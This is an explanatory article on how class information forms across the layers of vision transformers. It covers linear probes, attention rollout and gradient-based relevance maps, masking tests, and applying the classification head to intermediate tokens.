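# How class information forms across the layers of a vision transformer, read with attribution maps and t-SNE plots

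## Tokens, layers and three questions about class information

A vision transformer is a neural network for images. It cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which changes every vector a little. In a classifier, a last step turns the result into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the design in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* by applying the transformer, then the standard architecture for language, to images with as few changes as possible.

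A vision transformer starts with vectors that each describe the colours of one small square of the image, and by the output a single vector is enough to pick one class out of a thousand. To study what happens in between, researchers rely heavily on heatmaps that score each patch for a class and scatter plots that show how the vectors group at each layer. Both are easy to make, but it is also easy to read too much into them, mostly because "the class is there at layer 6" can mean several different things.

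### One image through ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16 is the "base" size of the model, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned matrix turns into a vector of 768 numbers. The two 768s match by coincidence, since the "large" model turns the same patch into 1,024 numbers. To form a patch token, the network adds a learned vector for the patch's position, because nothing else in the design records where the patch came from.

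The model adds a class token, often written CLS, to the 196 patch tokens. This vector does not correspond to any part of the image. Its starting value is learned in training and is the same for every image, so any information it holds about a particular image must come from the patch tokens.

These 197 tokens go through 12 blocks, each with an attention step and an MLP step. In the attention step, every token receives a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. The weights depend on how well a "query" computed from the receiving token matches a "key" computed from each token. In ViT-B/16, 12 attention heads do this in parallel in each block. The MLP is a small two-layer network that works on each token separately, so information moves between tokens only in the attention step.

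Neither step replaces the token. Each adds its output to what was already there. For a token x entering a block:

x′ = x + Attention(LN(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(LN(x′))

Here x″ is the token that leaves the block, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a token's numbers to a standard range before each step. The attention step also uses the other 196 tokens, which the short notation omits.

Because each update is additive, a token is a vector of 768 numbers at every depth, and any matrix that can be applied to the last layer's tokens can also be applied to those of every earlier layer. The class token that leaves block 12 is its starting value plus 24 additions, so it makes sense to ask at what depth the important ones were made. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared the size of the vector carried forward with the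 size of what each step adds. In the first half of a ViT-B/16, the class token is mainly carried forward, while the patch tokens receive large additions. The pattern reverses in the second half.

After block 12 and a final normalisation comes the classification:

logits = E · x_cls

E is the classification head, a matrix with one row per class (1,000 rows of 768 numbers for ImageNet, the usual benchmark). A logit is a class's raw score. The logit for "zebra" is the dot product of the zebra row with the class token, so it is high when the token points along that row. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) call the rows class prototypes in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*. They also use the letter E for this matrix, while Dosovitskiy and colleagues use it for the matrix that encodes the patches.

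### Which tokens the classifier reads

The class token comes from language models, and a network can work without it. Instead, the network can average the patch tokens of the last layer and multiply the average by E. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues first tried this, it performed very poorly, but they traced the whole difference to the learning rate. With a suitable rate, the two designs work about equally well. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) also found similar performance, and dropped the class token to save memory. Adding a class token to 256 patches makes 257 tokens, and hardware that pads the count to a multiple of 128 then uses up to 50% more memory.

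Other models use both the class token and the patch tokens. DINOv2, a widely used model trained first without labels, has a classification head that takes the class token concatenated with the mean of the patch tokens.

The choice hardly affects accuracy, but it strongly affects what the patch tokens look like, because training changes a network by following the error back from the logits through whatever fed into them. In a class-token model, the patch tokens that leave the last block are not used for the prediction. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) points out that the training loss never reaches them. The patch tokens one block earlier do affect the prediction, since the last attention step draws on them, but training only makes them useful to the class token and does not directly push them to resemble a class prototype.

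When the model averages the patch tokens, multiplying E by the average gives the same result as multiplying E by each token and averaging the scores, provided any normalisation comes before the averaging. Each logit is therefore the mean of the 196 patch tokens' scores, and training pushes each token towards the correct row of E.

Raghu and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 models to classify images either from a class token or from the average of the tokens, then fitted new classifiers to single tokens. In the averaging model, one patch token from the highest layers classified the image about as well as all the tokens pooled together. Single patch tokens did poorly in the class-token model, and the researchers suggest this is probably because they still contained information about their own part of the image. Someone who looked only at patch tokens would conclude that class information forms late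 and weakly in the class-token model and strongly in the averaging model, when the main difference is where the classifier was attached.

Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, group the common methods of training without class labels by which tokens the loss is applied to. Most apply it to the class token alone, including DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden patches, apply it to patch tokens alone. DINOv2 has separate losses for the class token and the patch tokens.

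The code for an experiment does not always use the token the model was trained with, so this is worth checking. *Lab Note* (2026), a short set of experiments on five pretrained models, includes a CLIP model that was trained through its class token but whose classifier, in the version tested, used the average of the patch tokens. Its accuracy was poor, and a new classifier fitted to the final class token did better.

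### Linear probes and nearest neighbours

The standard way to find out whether a layer holds class information is to train a small classifier on its output. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. One runs labelled images through the trained network, saves the vector h that each image produces at the chosen layer, and fits a new classifier, softmax(W·h + b), where the softmax turns scores into probabilities. Fitting changes only W and b, not the network. The probe's accuracy on images held out from the fitting is the measure for that layer. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system.

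In ResNet-50, a convolutional network (an older design for images), their probes had an error of 99% on the raw pixels and 31% at the last layer they list, with an almost unbroken fall in between. A layer can only pass on or lose information about the image, not add to it, so the error falls because deeper layers put the information in a more usable form. The pixels of a lion photograph determine that it shows a lion, but no weighted sum of their values is enough to identify the lion. A probe therefore measures how easily a linear classifier can get at the class, and a high error does not show that the information is missing.

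The rule about information applies to all the tokens of a layer together. A single token can gain information, and the class token must, since it starts with none.

Probe scores also need a baseline. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained network cut the probe error from 8% to 2%, so a good score need not reflect anything the network learned. The score also depends on the capacity of the probe, as *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) stresses, and on the amount of training data. Raghu and colleagues fitted their probes on ten images per class, while *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) trains a linear layer for 100 passes over its data. It is therefore reasonable to compare layers within one experiment, but usually not to compare percentages across papers.

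Nearest-neighbour (k-NN) accuracy requires no fitting. To classify a new image, one finds the k labelled training images with the most similar vectors and takes a vote among their labels. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO, used k-NN partly because linear probes had proved sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and chose k = 20 after trying several values. *Two Global Crops Suffice* uses k = 10, and *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) reports the best accuracy from five values of k between 5 and 100.

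The two measures can give different results because a probe may rely only on a few useful directions, whereas k-NN compares whole vectors, including what they encode about background and lighting. A layer therefore scores well on k-NN only if class accounts for much of the similarity between its vectors. The gap is small for the DINO version of ViT-B/16, which scores 78.2% with the probe and 76.1% with k-NN. It is larger for a smaller vision transformer trained with MoCo v2, another label-free method, which scores 72.7% with the probe and 64.4% with k-NN.

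### Two kinds of picture

A class attribution map gives each patch position a score for one chosen class, usually shown as a 14 by 14 heatmap over the image. In relevance maps, the scores come from tracing the class's logit back through the network to the patches. In patch-decoding maps, they come from applying E to each patch token. Gosthipaty and Paul (2022), in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, demonstrate attention rollout, which multiplies together the attention weights of successive blocks. This calculation doesn't use a class, so an image has the same rollout map for every class, and the result is not a class attribution map.

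A t-SNE plot shows many vectors from one layer as dots in two dimensions, placed so that close neighbours in the original 768 dimensions tend to stay close. The method does not use the class labels, which are used only to colour the dots afterwards. *DINOv2 Rocks Geological Image Analysis* (2024), for instance, plots DINOv2's vectors for sandstone images this way. A dot can represent a whole image or a single patch, and the two kinds of plot need to be read differently.

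### Readable, in the classifier's form, used

The claim that class information is present at layer 6 can mean three things. The weakest is that the information is readable, meaning that a new classifier fitted to that layer can recover the class. Probes and k-NN test this. A stronger claim is that the information is already in the classifier's own form, so that E ranks the correct class highly without refitting. A separate claim is that the network uses the information, meaning that its output would change if the information did. Testing that requires an intervention such as activation patching, in which one copies a vector from one image's run into another's and checks whether the prediction changes.

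An invented example shows how the three questions differ. A network without normalisation has two classes, cat and dog, and each of its tokens has three numbers. The cat row of E is (1, 0, 0) and the dog row is (0, 1, 0), so the cat score is the class token's first number and the dog score is its second. After block 4, the class token is (0.2, 0.2, 1) for every cat image and (0.2, 0.2, −1) for every dog image. A linear probe at block 4 classifies every image correctly by using the third number, but E gives both classes a score of 0.2 on every image.

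Suppose no later block responds to the third number, and in block 11 the class token gets the class information from the patch tokens, ending at (3.2, 0.2, 1) for a cat. If we replace the cat's class token after block 4 with one from a dog image, the final token becomes (3.2, 0.2, −1), but the scores are still 3.2 and 0.2 and the network still predicts "cat". The class was perfectly readable from the class token at block 4, but it was not in the classifier's form and the network did not use it.

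We would get another combination if the MLP in block 7 added the third number to the first and block 11 contributed nothing. E would still give a tie at block 4, but the swap would now change the answer. Information can therefore affect the network's answer well before it affects E's result.

The three properties are not wholly independent. E is a linear classifier, so a well-fitted probe should be able to recover the class wherever E can. In real models, a probe can often recover the class where E cannot. In *Lab Note*, E applied to the class token at layer 5 of a ViT-B/16 picks the correct class only about 10% of the time, and probes fitted to each layer do substantially better than E over the earlier layers.

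Whether the model uses the class information in a token is a separate question. When Vilas and colleagues applied E to the last-block patch tokens of a ViT-B/16, the correct class ranked first for most of them. These tokens hold class information in exactly the form the classifier uses, but it has no effect on the answer because no later step takes them as input. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the opposite in a vision transformer fine-tuned to count shapes. Copying one shape's token between images at the middle layers could change the predicted count, even though probes recovered the count from such tokens only weakly.

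## Relevance maps: tracing a class score back to the patches

The best-known method for making relevance maps of vision transformers builds on attention rollout, which does not involve a class at all.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) developed rollout for text in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They found that attention weights in the upper layers of a small language classifier were almost uniform. Such weights reveal little about the input words because every token at that depth contains information from many others, so rollout traces the weights back to the input.

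For each layer, one averages the attention weights over the heads. The result is a matrix W in which row i lists how much token i takes from every token. A token also keeps its old value, because each step only adds to it, so one adds the identity matrix I and halves the sum to keep each row's total at 1:

A = ½W + ½I

One then multiplies the matrices A of all the layers, with the last layer on the left. The class token's row of the product contains the rollout map.

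Take an invented case with a class token, two patches P and Q, and two layers. In layer 2, one head gives the class token the weights (0.2, 0.8, 0) for the class token, P and Q, and a second head gives (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The average is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Adding the identity and halving gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). In layer 1, the same steps lead to these rows:

- class token: (0.6, 0.2, 0.2)
- P: (0, 0.7, 0.3)
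- Q: (0, 0.1, 0.9)

The class token's row of the product is then

0.6 × (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) + 0.3 × (0, 0.7, 0.3) + 0.1 × (0, 0.1, 0.9) = (0.36, 0.34, 0.30)

In layer 2 the class token takes three times as much from P as from Q. But P took in some of Q in layer 1, and the class token had already taken equally from both patches, so the two patches end up with almost equal relevance.

Suppose patch P shows a cat and patch Q a dog. Rollout gives them 0.34 and 0.30 for both the "cat" and "dog" classes, because only the rows of the classification head E distinguish the two classes, and rollout never uses E. It also ignores the MLPs and the content that tokens pass to each other, and it cannot tell a patch that raises a score from one that lowers it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as describing only propagation through attention, not the exact evolution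 of the token vectors.

The original evidence for rollout also varies a lot between models. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer network to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, then blanked out each word in turn to see how much the prediction depended on it. At the last layer, rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these effects, against 0.29 for raw attention weights. For a pretrained model fine-tuned to judge sentiment, they compared both sets of weights with input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.09.

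### Making the map depend on the class

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) keeps the multiplication across layers but replaces the attention weights with numbers that depend on the chosen class. The calculation has three stages.

The first stage passes relevance backwards, starting with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all others. At each learned layer, every output divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions (input times weight). If an output has relevance 1 and its inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, the first two receive 0.75 and 0.25 and the third receives nothing. The total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next. This is a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that assumes activations are never negative.

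The second stage deals with two operations that combine two computed quantities without learned weights: the addition after each step, and the multiplication of attention weights by the vectors they apply to. Suppose a token holds the value 100 and a step adds −99. Dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion to these values gives the two parts relevances of 100 and −99. These still sum to 1, but they can become very large over 24 additions. In the attention product, proportional sharing does not generally preserve the total. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the two parts so that each receives a share of the incoming relevance in proportion to its absolute size, which in this example is 100/199 and 99/199, or about half each.

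In the third stage, the gradient comes in. For every attention weight, one computes the derivative of the class's score with respect to that weight, which measures how much the score would rise if token i attended slightly more to token j. One multiplies this gradient ∇A by the relevance R of the same weight, sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads and adds the identity:

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A × R)⁺

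The product of these matrices across all blocks replaces the rollout product. The class token's row, excluding the entry for the class token itself, has one value per patch. These values form a 14 by 14 grid, which interpolation enlarges to the size of the image.

In the cat-and-dog example, assume a single head and that layer 1 contributes only the identity. For "cat", let the products of gradient and relevance in the class token's row of layer 2 be 0.6 for P and −0.1 for Q. The row of Ā is then (1, 0.6, 0), and the map marks only P. For "dog", let the products be −0.2 for P and 0.6 for Q. The row is then (1, 0, 0.6), and the map marks only Q. The attention weights are the same in both cases.

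LRP also starts from a chosen class, but Chefer and colleagues found that its maps stayed roughly the same whichever class they chose. On images with two objects, only their own method and Grad-CAM produced different maps for the two classes. Grad-CAM weights the features of a single layer by the gradient, and they did not find its maps convincing.

The method merges all the blocks into one map per class, so it does not show at what depth the class information appeared. Vilas and colleagues address this limitation with a separate gradient map for each block, which the next section covers along with their other readings.

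### Two later variants

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the backward pass by replacing the ordinary derivative rules with hand-designed ones for some components of the transformer. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which applies AttnLRP to language models, describes it as a modification of input-times-gradient, a method that multiplies each value in a network by the derivative of the output with respect to that value.

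BiCAM, introduced in *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026), keeps the negative values in its relevance maps. It starts from the "value" vector that a patch token sends to any token attending to it. For each patch and head, it takes the dot product of this vector with the gradient of the class score at the class token's attention output, then multiplies by the attention weight. The result estimates how much the patch's value vector raised or lowered the score. On a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" is the reverse. A negative value means only that a small step in the direction of the value vector would lower the score, so it does not establish what the network would predict if the zebra were absent.

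BiCAM also sums the maps from only the last two thirds of the blocks, whereas rollout multiplies matrices from all of them. Su and Luo justify leaving out the early blocks by citing Raghu and colleagues for the view that information separating the classes is concentrated in the later layers. Because the method assumes that class information forms late, a BiCAM map cannot be independent evidence for it.

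### When the class score splits exactly

When a model averages its patch tokens, each class logit is the mean of the tokens' scores for that class, so the last layer requires no backward rules. If four tokens score 8, 2, 1 and 1 for "dog", the logit is 3, and the first token contributes 2. Class activation mapping, a method from convolutional networks, displays these contributions as a heatmap. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) describes the same calculation for vision transformers. At the last layer of these models, the relevance map and the patch-decoding map are the same.

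The token scores add up exactly to the logit only if the classification head is linear. Karjauv also trained models with a three-layer head, which breaks this sum. In a small convolutional network, the change cut the share of object cells with the correct top class from 52.8% to 16.3%, although image accuracy rose slightly. In a small vision transformer, the share fell only from 49.7% to 47.4%. Karjauv attributes this smaller drop to attention having already given each token enough context to classify the image without pooling.

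The same context makes even an exact split hard to interpret. Each term belongs to a position in the last layer, but the token at that position may carry information from other patches. If a token that started as a piece of sky has taken in information about a dog, its "dog" score appears on the sky. The map therefore does not identify the input patch that supplied the evidence.

Karjauv's occlusion test indicates how common this is. Swin and MaxViT are image models that use attention and average their final grid. The correct class scored highest in at least one background cell in 89.2% of ImageNet images for Swin and 90.3% for MaxViT. When Karjauv covered the object and ran the network again, these figures fell to 35.8% and 37.9%. For the plain vision transformer trained for the same paper, the figure fell from 71.9% to 22.1%. Much of the class evidence at background positions therefore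 depended on the object being visible. What remained may reflect context, such as the court and players around a basketball, but the figures estimate this only loosely because the mask itself can change the prediction. In one test on a convolutional network, Karjauv used an image generator to remove a spider from its web, and adding the mask to the edited image still changed some web cells from "spider web" to "garden spider".

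SAP-ViT, a classifier for medical images, attempts to go from the output token back to the input. Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, drop the class token from the final classification and use a weighted sum of the last-layer patch tokens. A small network assigns each token i a weight αᵢ, and the logit for class c becomes

logit_c = b_c + Σᵢ αᵢ (w_c · eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the token, w_c the class's row in the head and b_c a constant. A penalty in training concentrates the weights on a few tokens. For the most heavily weighted ones, a second network estimates what each token contains beyond its own patch, and compares this estimate with every input patch. The sum of these comparisons is the final map.

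Zhang and colleagues call the result an approximate association and do not present it as a causal account. Two design details further weaken it as evidence about a class. The method picks tokens by αᵢ, which is the same for every class, so the final map is also the same for every class, even though the terms in the formula differ between classes. And the second network is trained partly to make its estimates resemble the token's own input patch, which probably favours maps that land on the selected positions. Removing that part of the training makes the maps perform worse, and on brain scans it lowered a perturbation score of the kind described next from 0.333 to 0.087.

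### Testing a map by masking the image

Researchers usually test relevance maps by masking more and more of the image and recording the network's accuracy as they do so. In a positive perturbation test, they mask the most relevant pixels first. If the map is good, accuracy collapses early, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. In a negative perturbation test, they mask the least relevant pixels first, so accuracy should stay high for longer and a larger area is better.

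Chefer and colleagues ran both tests with a ViT-base on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, masking between 10% and 90% of the pixels. With maps for the predicted class, their method scored 17.03 on the positive test and 54.16 on the negative one (areas in percent). Rollout scored 20.05 and 53.1, and LRP 41.94 and 43.49. With maps for the correct class, their method's scores improved slightly to 16.04 and 55.04.

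The margin over rollout is small considering that rollout ignores the class. This is probably because a typical ImageNet photograph has one main object, and hiding that object hurts the prediction whether or not the map is specific to its class. If so, the gap should widen on images with several objects, and it does in Su and Luo's 2026 comparison. They removed all 196 patches one at a time and calculated the least-important-first area minus the most-important-first area, so a higher score is better. VOC and COCO images often contain several kinds of object, and AG-CAM is another method that combines attention with class gradients.

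| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AG-CAM | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

BiCAM has the best overall score on all three datasets, though AG-CAM does slightly better on the most-important-first half of the ImageNet test (0.161 against 0.165; lower is better). The differences among the three class-specific methods are small compared with their lead over rollout on the two-class images.

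SAP-ViT's results are harder to compare. Zhang and colleagues used a similar pair of tests, insertion and deletion, which reveal or remove the most relevant regions first. The mean gap between the two scores over four medical datasets was 0.216 for SAP-ViT and 0.132 for rollout. But the rollout maps explained a standard vision transformer and the SAP-ViT maps explained SAP-ViT, so the difference could come partly from the networks. On pneumonia X-rays, SAP-ViT scored 0.130 and LIME, a general-purpose masking method, scored 0.248.

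Chefer and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. Using only the last block gave scores of 18.01 and 52.43, close to the full result, while using a single block near the input gave 27.33 and 37.42. Early blocks may still contribute much to the class, because these scores measure how well one block's attention ranks the input patches, and an early block can build features that every later step depends on without ranking the patches well. Replacing the gradient with the plain attention weight also caused only a small loss, giving 18.23 and 52.88, but this comparison used only the predicted class, so it did not test whether the gradient separates one class from another.

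Perturbation tests give some evidence of what the network uses, because they measure changes in its own output. But they only test whether it uses particular image regions, not whether it uses the class information held in a particular token at a particular layer. They also rely on images unlike any in training. Zhang and colleagues point out that a heavily masked photograph may fall outside the range of images the classifier has learned to handle, and that the classifier's accuracy may drop for that reason alone.

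### Maps that find the object

A second common test compares the map with an outline of the object or a box around it. Su and Luo turned ImageNet maps into regions by keeping values above half of the range, then measured their overlap with the object. Rollout scored 0.36 and Chefer's method only 0.20, the reverse of their order in the masking test. The regions from Chefer's method were small, so although about 91% of their area lay on the object, they covered only 22% of it. The choice of cut-off can matter as much as the map. In Chefer's original paper, which used different images and the average value as the cut-off, the method beat rollout by 62% to 55%.

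Su and Luo faced a similar trade-off when they designed BiCAM. On VOC, summing the maps of the last eight blocks gave an overlap with the object of 0.37, compared with 0.28 for all twelve. The masking score, which measures how well a map shows what the prediction depended on, was slightly better with all twelve, at 0.47 against 0.46. They chose to use the last eight blocks.

bViT, a model that applies one transformer block 12 times instead of using 12 different blocks, shows a clearer separation between finding the object and recognising its class. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues, 2026) reports an ImageNet accuracy of 77.9% for bViT, against 78.9% for an ordinary ViT-B with ten times as many parameters. Because bViT uses the same attention heads at every step, one can follow a single head through the whole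 computation, which is not possible in an ordinary vision transformer.

Byra and colleagues measured accuracy after each step by stopping the network there and taking its prediction. They measured localisation at each step with the "pointing game" on 12,419 images with object outlines, counting a hit when the patch the class token attends to most lies inside the object. Accuracy stayed low for about six steps and then rose sharply. The best head's hit rate peaked about halfway through and then declined while accuracy was still improving. The average over all heads followed a similar but weaker pattern.

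The accuracy curve measures whether the class is in a form the network's classifier can use, so a probe fitted to the middle steps might have found class information earlier. The late decline in hits does not necessarily mean that the network has stopped using information about the object. Karjauv's occlusion results suggest that background tokens can carry evidence about the object by the last layer, so a head that attends to the background may still be collecting that evidence. Still, attention located the object best when the classifier's accuracy was far below its peak.

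Something similar happens in DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 separate blocks. In *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*, Im, Kim and colleagues (2026) plotted the class token's attention for a photograph of a polecat. It was noisy in the early layers, focused on the animal in the middle ones and shifted towards parts of the background at the end. This is only one image, but they also test attention in practice by using it in the small network to choose which patches to send to a larger network for classification. Rollout maps mostly highlight the main object, while last-layer attention often highlights the background. Yet in earlier work they cite, choosing patches by rollout led to lower accuracy, except when only a small fraction was sent. Im and colleagues attribute this to noise from the early layers and get better results by applying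 rollout to layers 7 to 12 only.

An attention map can therefore highlight the object without highlighting the patches that matter most for classification. It can also highlight the object before the network's classifier can predict its class correctly. A network can separate an animal from its background without distinguishing a polecat from a ferret, so a map that highlights the object is not by itself evidence of class information.

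## Reading every layer with the classifier's own weights

To find the depth at which the class appears, Vilas and colleagues applied the classification head E to the patch tokens after every block and recorded how highly the correct class ranked. Ghiasi and colleagues had already found class information in the last block's patch tokens, but Vilas and colleagues were the first to trace it through the earlier blocks.

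### The logit lens

The idea comes from language models. GPT-2 predicts the next piece of text by multiplying the last layer's vector by an output matrix, which gives a score to each of 50,257 vocabulary entries. In the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist multiplied the vectors of earlier layers by the same matrix and called this the logit lens. In a 48-layer GPT-2, the first layers sometimes gave nonsense, but later layers gave sensible guesses that gradually approached the final answer, often well before the last layer. After the words "GPT-3, an", for example, the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive".

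Reading layers this way is harder for images than for text. During training, GPT-2 applies its output matrix at every position in the text, but most vision transformers apply E only to the class token, so E is not guaranteed to give a sensible result on a patch token. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to turn words into vectors and to turn vectors back into scores for words. In a vision transformer, the matrix that encodes the pixels is unrelated to E, so a patch token starts out in a form unrelated to classes.

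### What an identifiability score means

Vilas and colleagues score each token by the rank of the correct class:

r = 1 − k / |C|

Here |C| is the number of classes and k is the number of classes with a higher logit than the correct one. If the correct class ranks 51st of 1,000, then k is 50 and the class identifiability is 0.95. With 1,000 classes, the score ranges from 1 when the correct class ranks first to 0.001 when it ranks last, and a random ranking averages about 0.5.

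A classifier reading a token with a score of 0.95 would get the image wrong even with five guesses, because the correct class ranks only about 50th out of 1,000. Suppose 400 of the classes are animals, and a token contains only the information that the image shows an animal. The correct class then ranks somewhere in the top 400, and the average score is about 0.8, although the token has no information that distinguishes a zebra from a goldfish.

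They therefore also report the class identifiability rate, the percentage of tokens with a score of exactly 1. With 1,000 classes, random ranking would give a rate of 0.1%. The same mean score can occur with very different rates. If the correct class ranks first for half the tokens and 501st for the rest, the mean score is 0.75 and the rate is 50%. If it ranks 251st for every token, the mean is still 0.75 but the rate is zero.

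### Seven models

The test images were five random validation images per class from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with object outlines. Besides ViT-B/16, the seven models included ViT-B/32, which has larger patches, and ViT-L/16, which has 24 blocks. "MIIL" was pretrained with better labels, "Refinement" has an extra module that aligns intermediate tokens with the classes, and "GAP" averages its patch tokens instead of using a class token. The last model classifies the small images in CIFAR-100 into 100 classes. The table gives percentages for the last block.

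| Model | Patch tokens with correct class first | Images with at least one such token | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.73 | 95.58 | 81.71 |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.04 | 97.45 | 85.69 |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.58 | 97.12 | 86.00 |
| MIIL | 78.52 | 95.52 | 86.26 |
| Refinement | 79.64 | 96.26 | 84.97 |
| GAP | 52.09 | 98.53 | 84.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.35 | – | – |

All the rates are far above chance, though the CIFAR-100 figure comes from an easier task with a chance level of 1%. They are surprisingly high for the class-token models, where the training loss doesn't depend on the patch tokens that the last block outputs. This is probably because a block applies the same weights to all its tokens, so training the last block to move the class token towards the correct prototype also affects the patch tokens.

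GAP's having the lowest rate is also odd, since its training pushes patch tokens towards the correct prototype. But an average can be right when many of its terms are wrong. If the correct class leads a rival by 5 points on 100 tokens and trails it by 1 point on the other 96, it leads by about 2 points on average while ranking ahead on only about half of the tokens. This may also be why Raghu and colleagues could classify images so well from single tokens of an averaging model. They fitted new classifiers to the tokens, which can pick up class information that E does not rank first.

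In every model tested on ImageNet-S, the share of images with at least one token for which the correct class ranks first is higher than the model's accuracy. Vilas and colleagues conclude that some tokens of misclassified images still hold information about the correct class. That seems right, but the comparison favors the tokens, because an image has 196 of them in ViT-B/16 and only one has to be correct, while the classifier makes one prediction per image. It would help to know how often a plausible wrong class also ranks first for at least one token.

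The mean identifiability of both patch and class tokens rose with depth in all seven models. Scores varied more among patch tokens than among class tokens, so some patches acquire class information before others.

The timing also depends on how the model divides the image. *Superpixel Tokenization for Vision Transformers* (2024) compares DeiT, which uses square patches, with SuiT, which uses irregular regions that follow the contents of the image. The classifier ranked the correct class first for SuiT's class token in earlier layers than for DeiT's. In the deeper layers, it did so almost as often for DeiT's patch tokens as for its class token, but less often for SuiT's patch tokens. The classifier can therefore read the correct class from a class token early without the patch tokens becoming equally readable.

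### Where patch tokens get the class from

When Vilas and colleagues set every attention weight between different patch tokens in ViT-B/32 to zero, the rate in the last block fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, which is practically chance. Removing the attention weights between the patch tokens and the class token instead did not change the rate.

The patch tokens therefore do not need the class token to acquire class information. The class token also did not work as a relay between patches. In the first experiment, each patch token could still attend to the class token, which could still attend to all the patches, but the rate fell sharply. The size of the fall is harder to interpret, because patch tokens that cannot attend to other patches take on values unlike any in training, and this may be partly why later steps fail.

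The object outlines separate patches on the object from patches showing its surroundings, or context patches. Identifiability rose earlier in object patches and ended higher. In the last block of ViT-B/32, it reached 71.91% for object patches and 56.24% for context patches. The class information in context patches could come from the surroundings themselves or from the object through attention, as with the background positions in Karjauv's occlusion test.

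To separate these explanations, Vilas and colleagues deleted either the object tokens or the context tokens at the input, after adding the position vectors, and measured the remaining group in the last block. Deleting the context lowered the rate for object patches from 71.91% to 44.70%, and deleting the object lowered the rate for context patches from 56.24% to 38.68%.

Both explanations seem partly right. The rate for context patches fell by about a third when the object was missing, but the correct class still came first far more often than expected by chance. The rate for object patches fell even more without their surroundings, so the context is useful even where the object is visible. However, the 38.68% may overstate what the surroundings alone reveal. Patches in ViT-B/32 are 32 pixels wide, so those along the outline can include a strip of the object. The remaining tokens also keep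 their positions, which leaves a gap in the shape of the object.

How well object and context patches separate also depends on how attention is designed. *LookHere* (2024) limits each attention head in a vision transformer to certain directions from a patch. On ImageNet-S, it applies a classifier trained on the class token to the patch tokens and maps the objects using each patch's top class. The overlap with the true outlines was at least 22 percentage points higher than for a model with 2D-RoPE, a common way of encoding positions. The paper proposes that this is because unrestricted attention in the deeper layers weakens the link between a token and its original place in the image.

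### What attention and the MLP add

Each step in a block adds a vector to the token, and E can be applied to that vector alone. Vilas and colleagues compared the vector's score for the correct class with the score of the token entering the step, and counted the tokens for which the vector scored higher.

For attention steps, the count was above chance in at least part of the network, and generally higher for the class token than for patch tokens. In the early and middle blocks, it was also higher for object patches than for context patches. For MLP steps, it was mostly below chance but peaked shortly before the end of the network, except in GAP. The formula, as written, is a strict test. If a token scores 5 for the correct class and the step adds a vector that scores 2, the total rises to 7 (ignoring normalisation), but the token is not counted. The low counts for early MLPs therefore do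 not mean that these steps lower the correct class's score.

To look inside the MLP, Vilas and colleagues treat it as a set of "key-value" pairs:

MLP(x) = GELU(x · W_in) · W_out

Each column of W_in is a key, a pattern to look for in the token. Each row of W_out is a value, a vector to add when the pattern is present. The model takes the dot product of the token and the key, applies GELU (a function that mostly removes negative numbers), and multiplies the value by the result before adding it. Attention steps have a similar structure, except that their keys also respond to other tokens, weighted by attention.

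A value has the same length as a token, so multiplying it by E gives a score for each class without running any image through the network. In the 11th block of ViT-B/32, the top-scoring classes for one value are rackets and several kinds of ball, and those for another are fruit and trays. Some groups include unrelated classes. In ViT-B/16, the top-scoring classes for one value are guinea pigs, beavers, hares and hamsters, but also catamarans.

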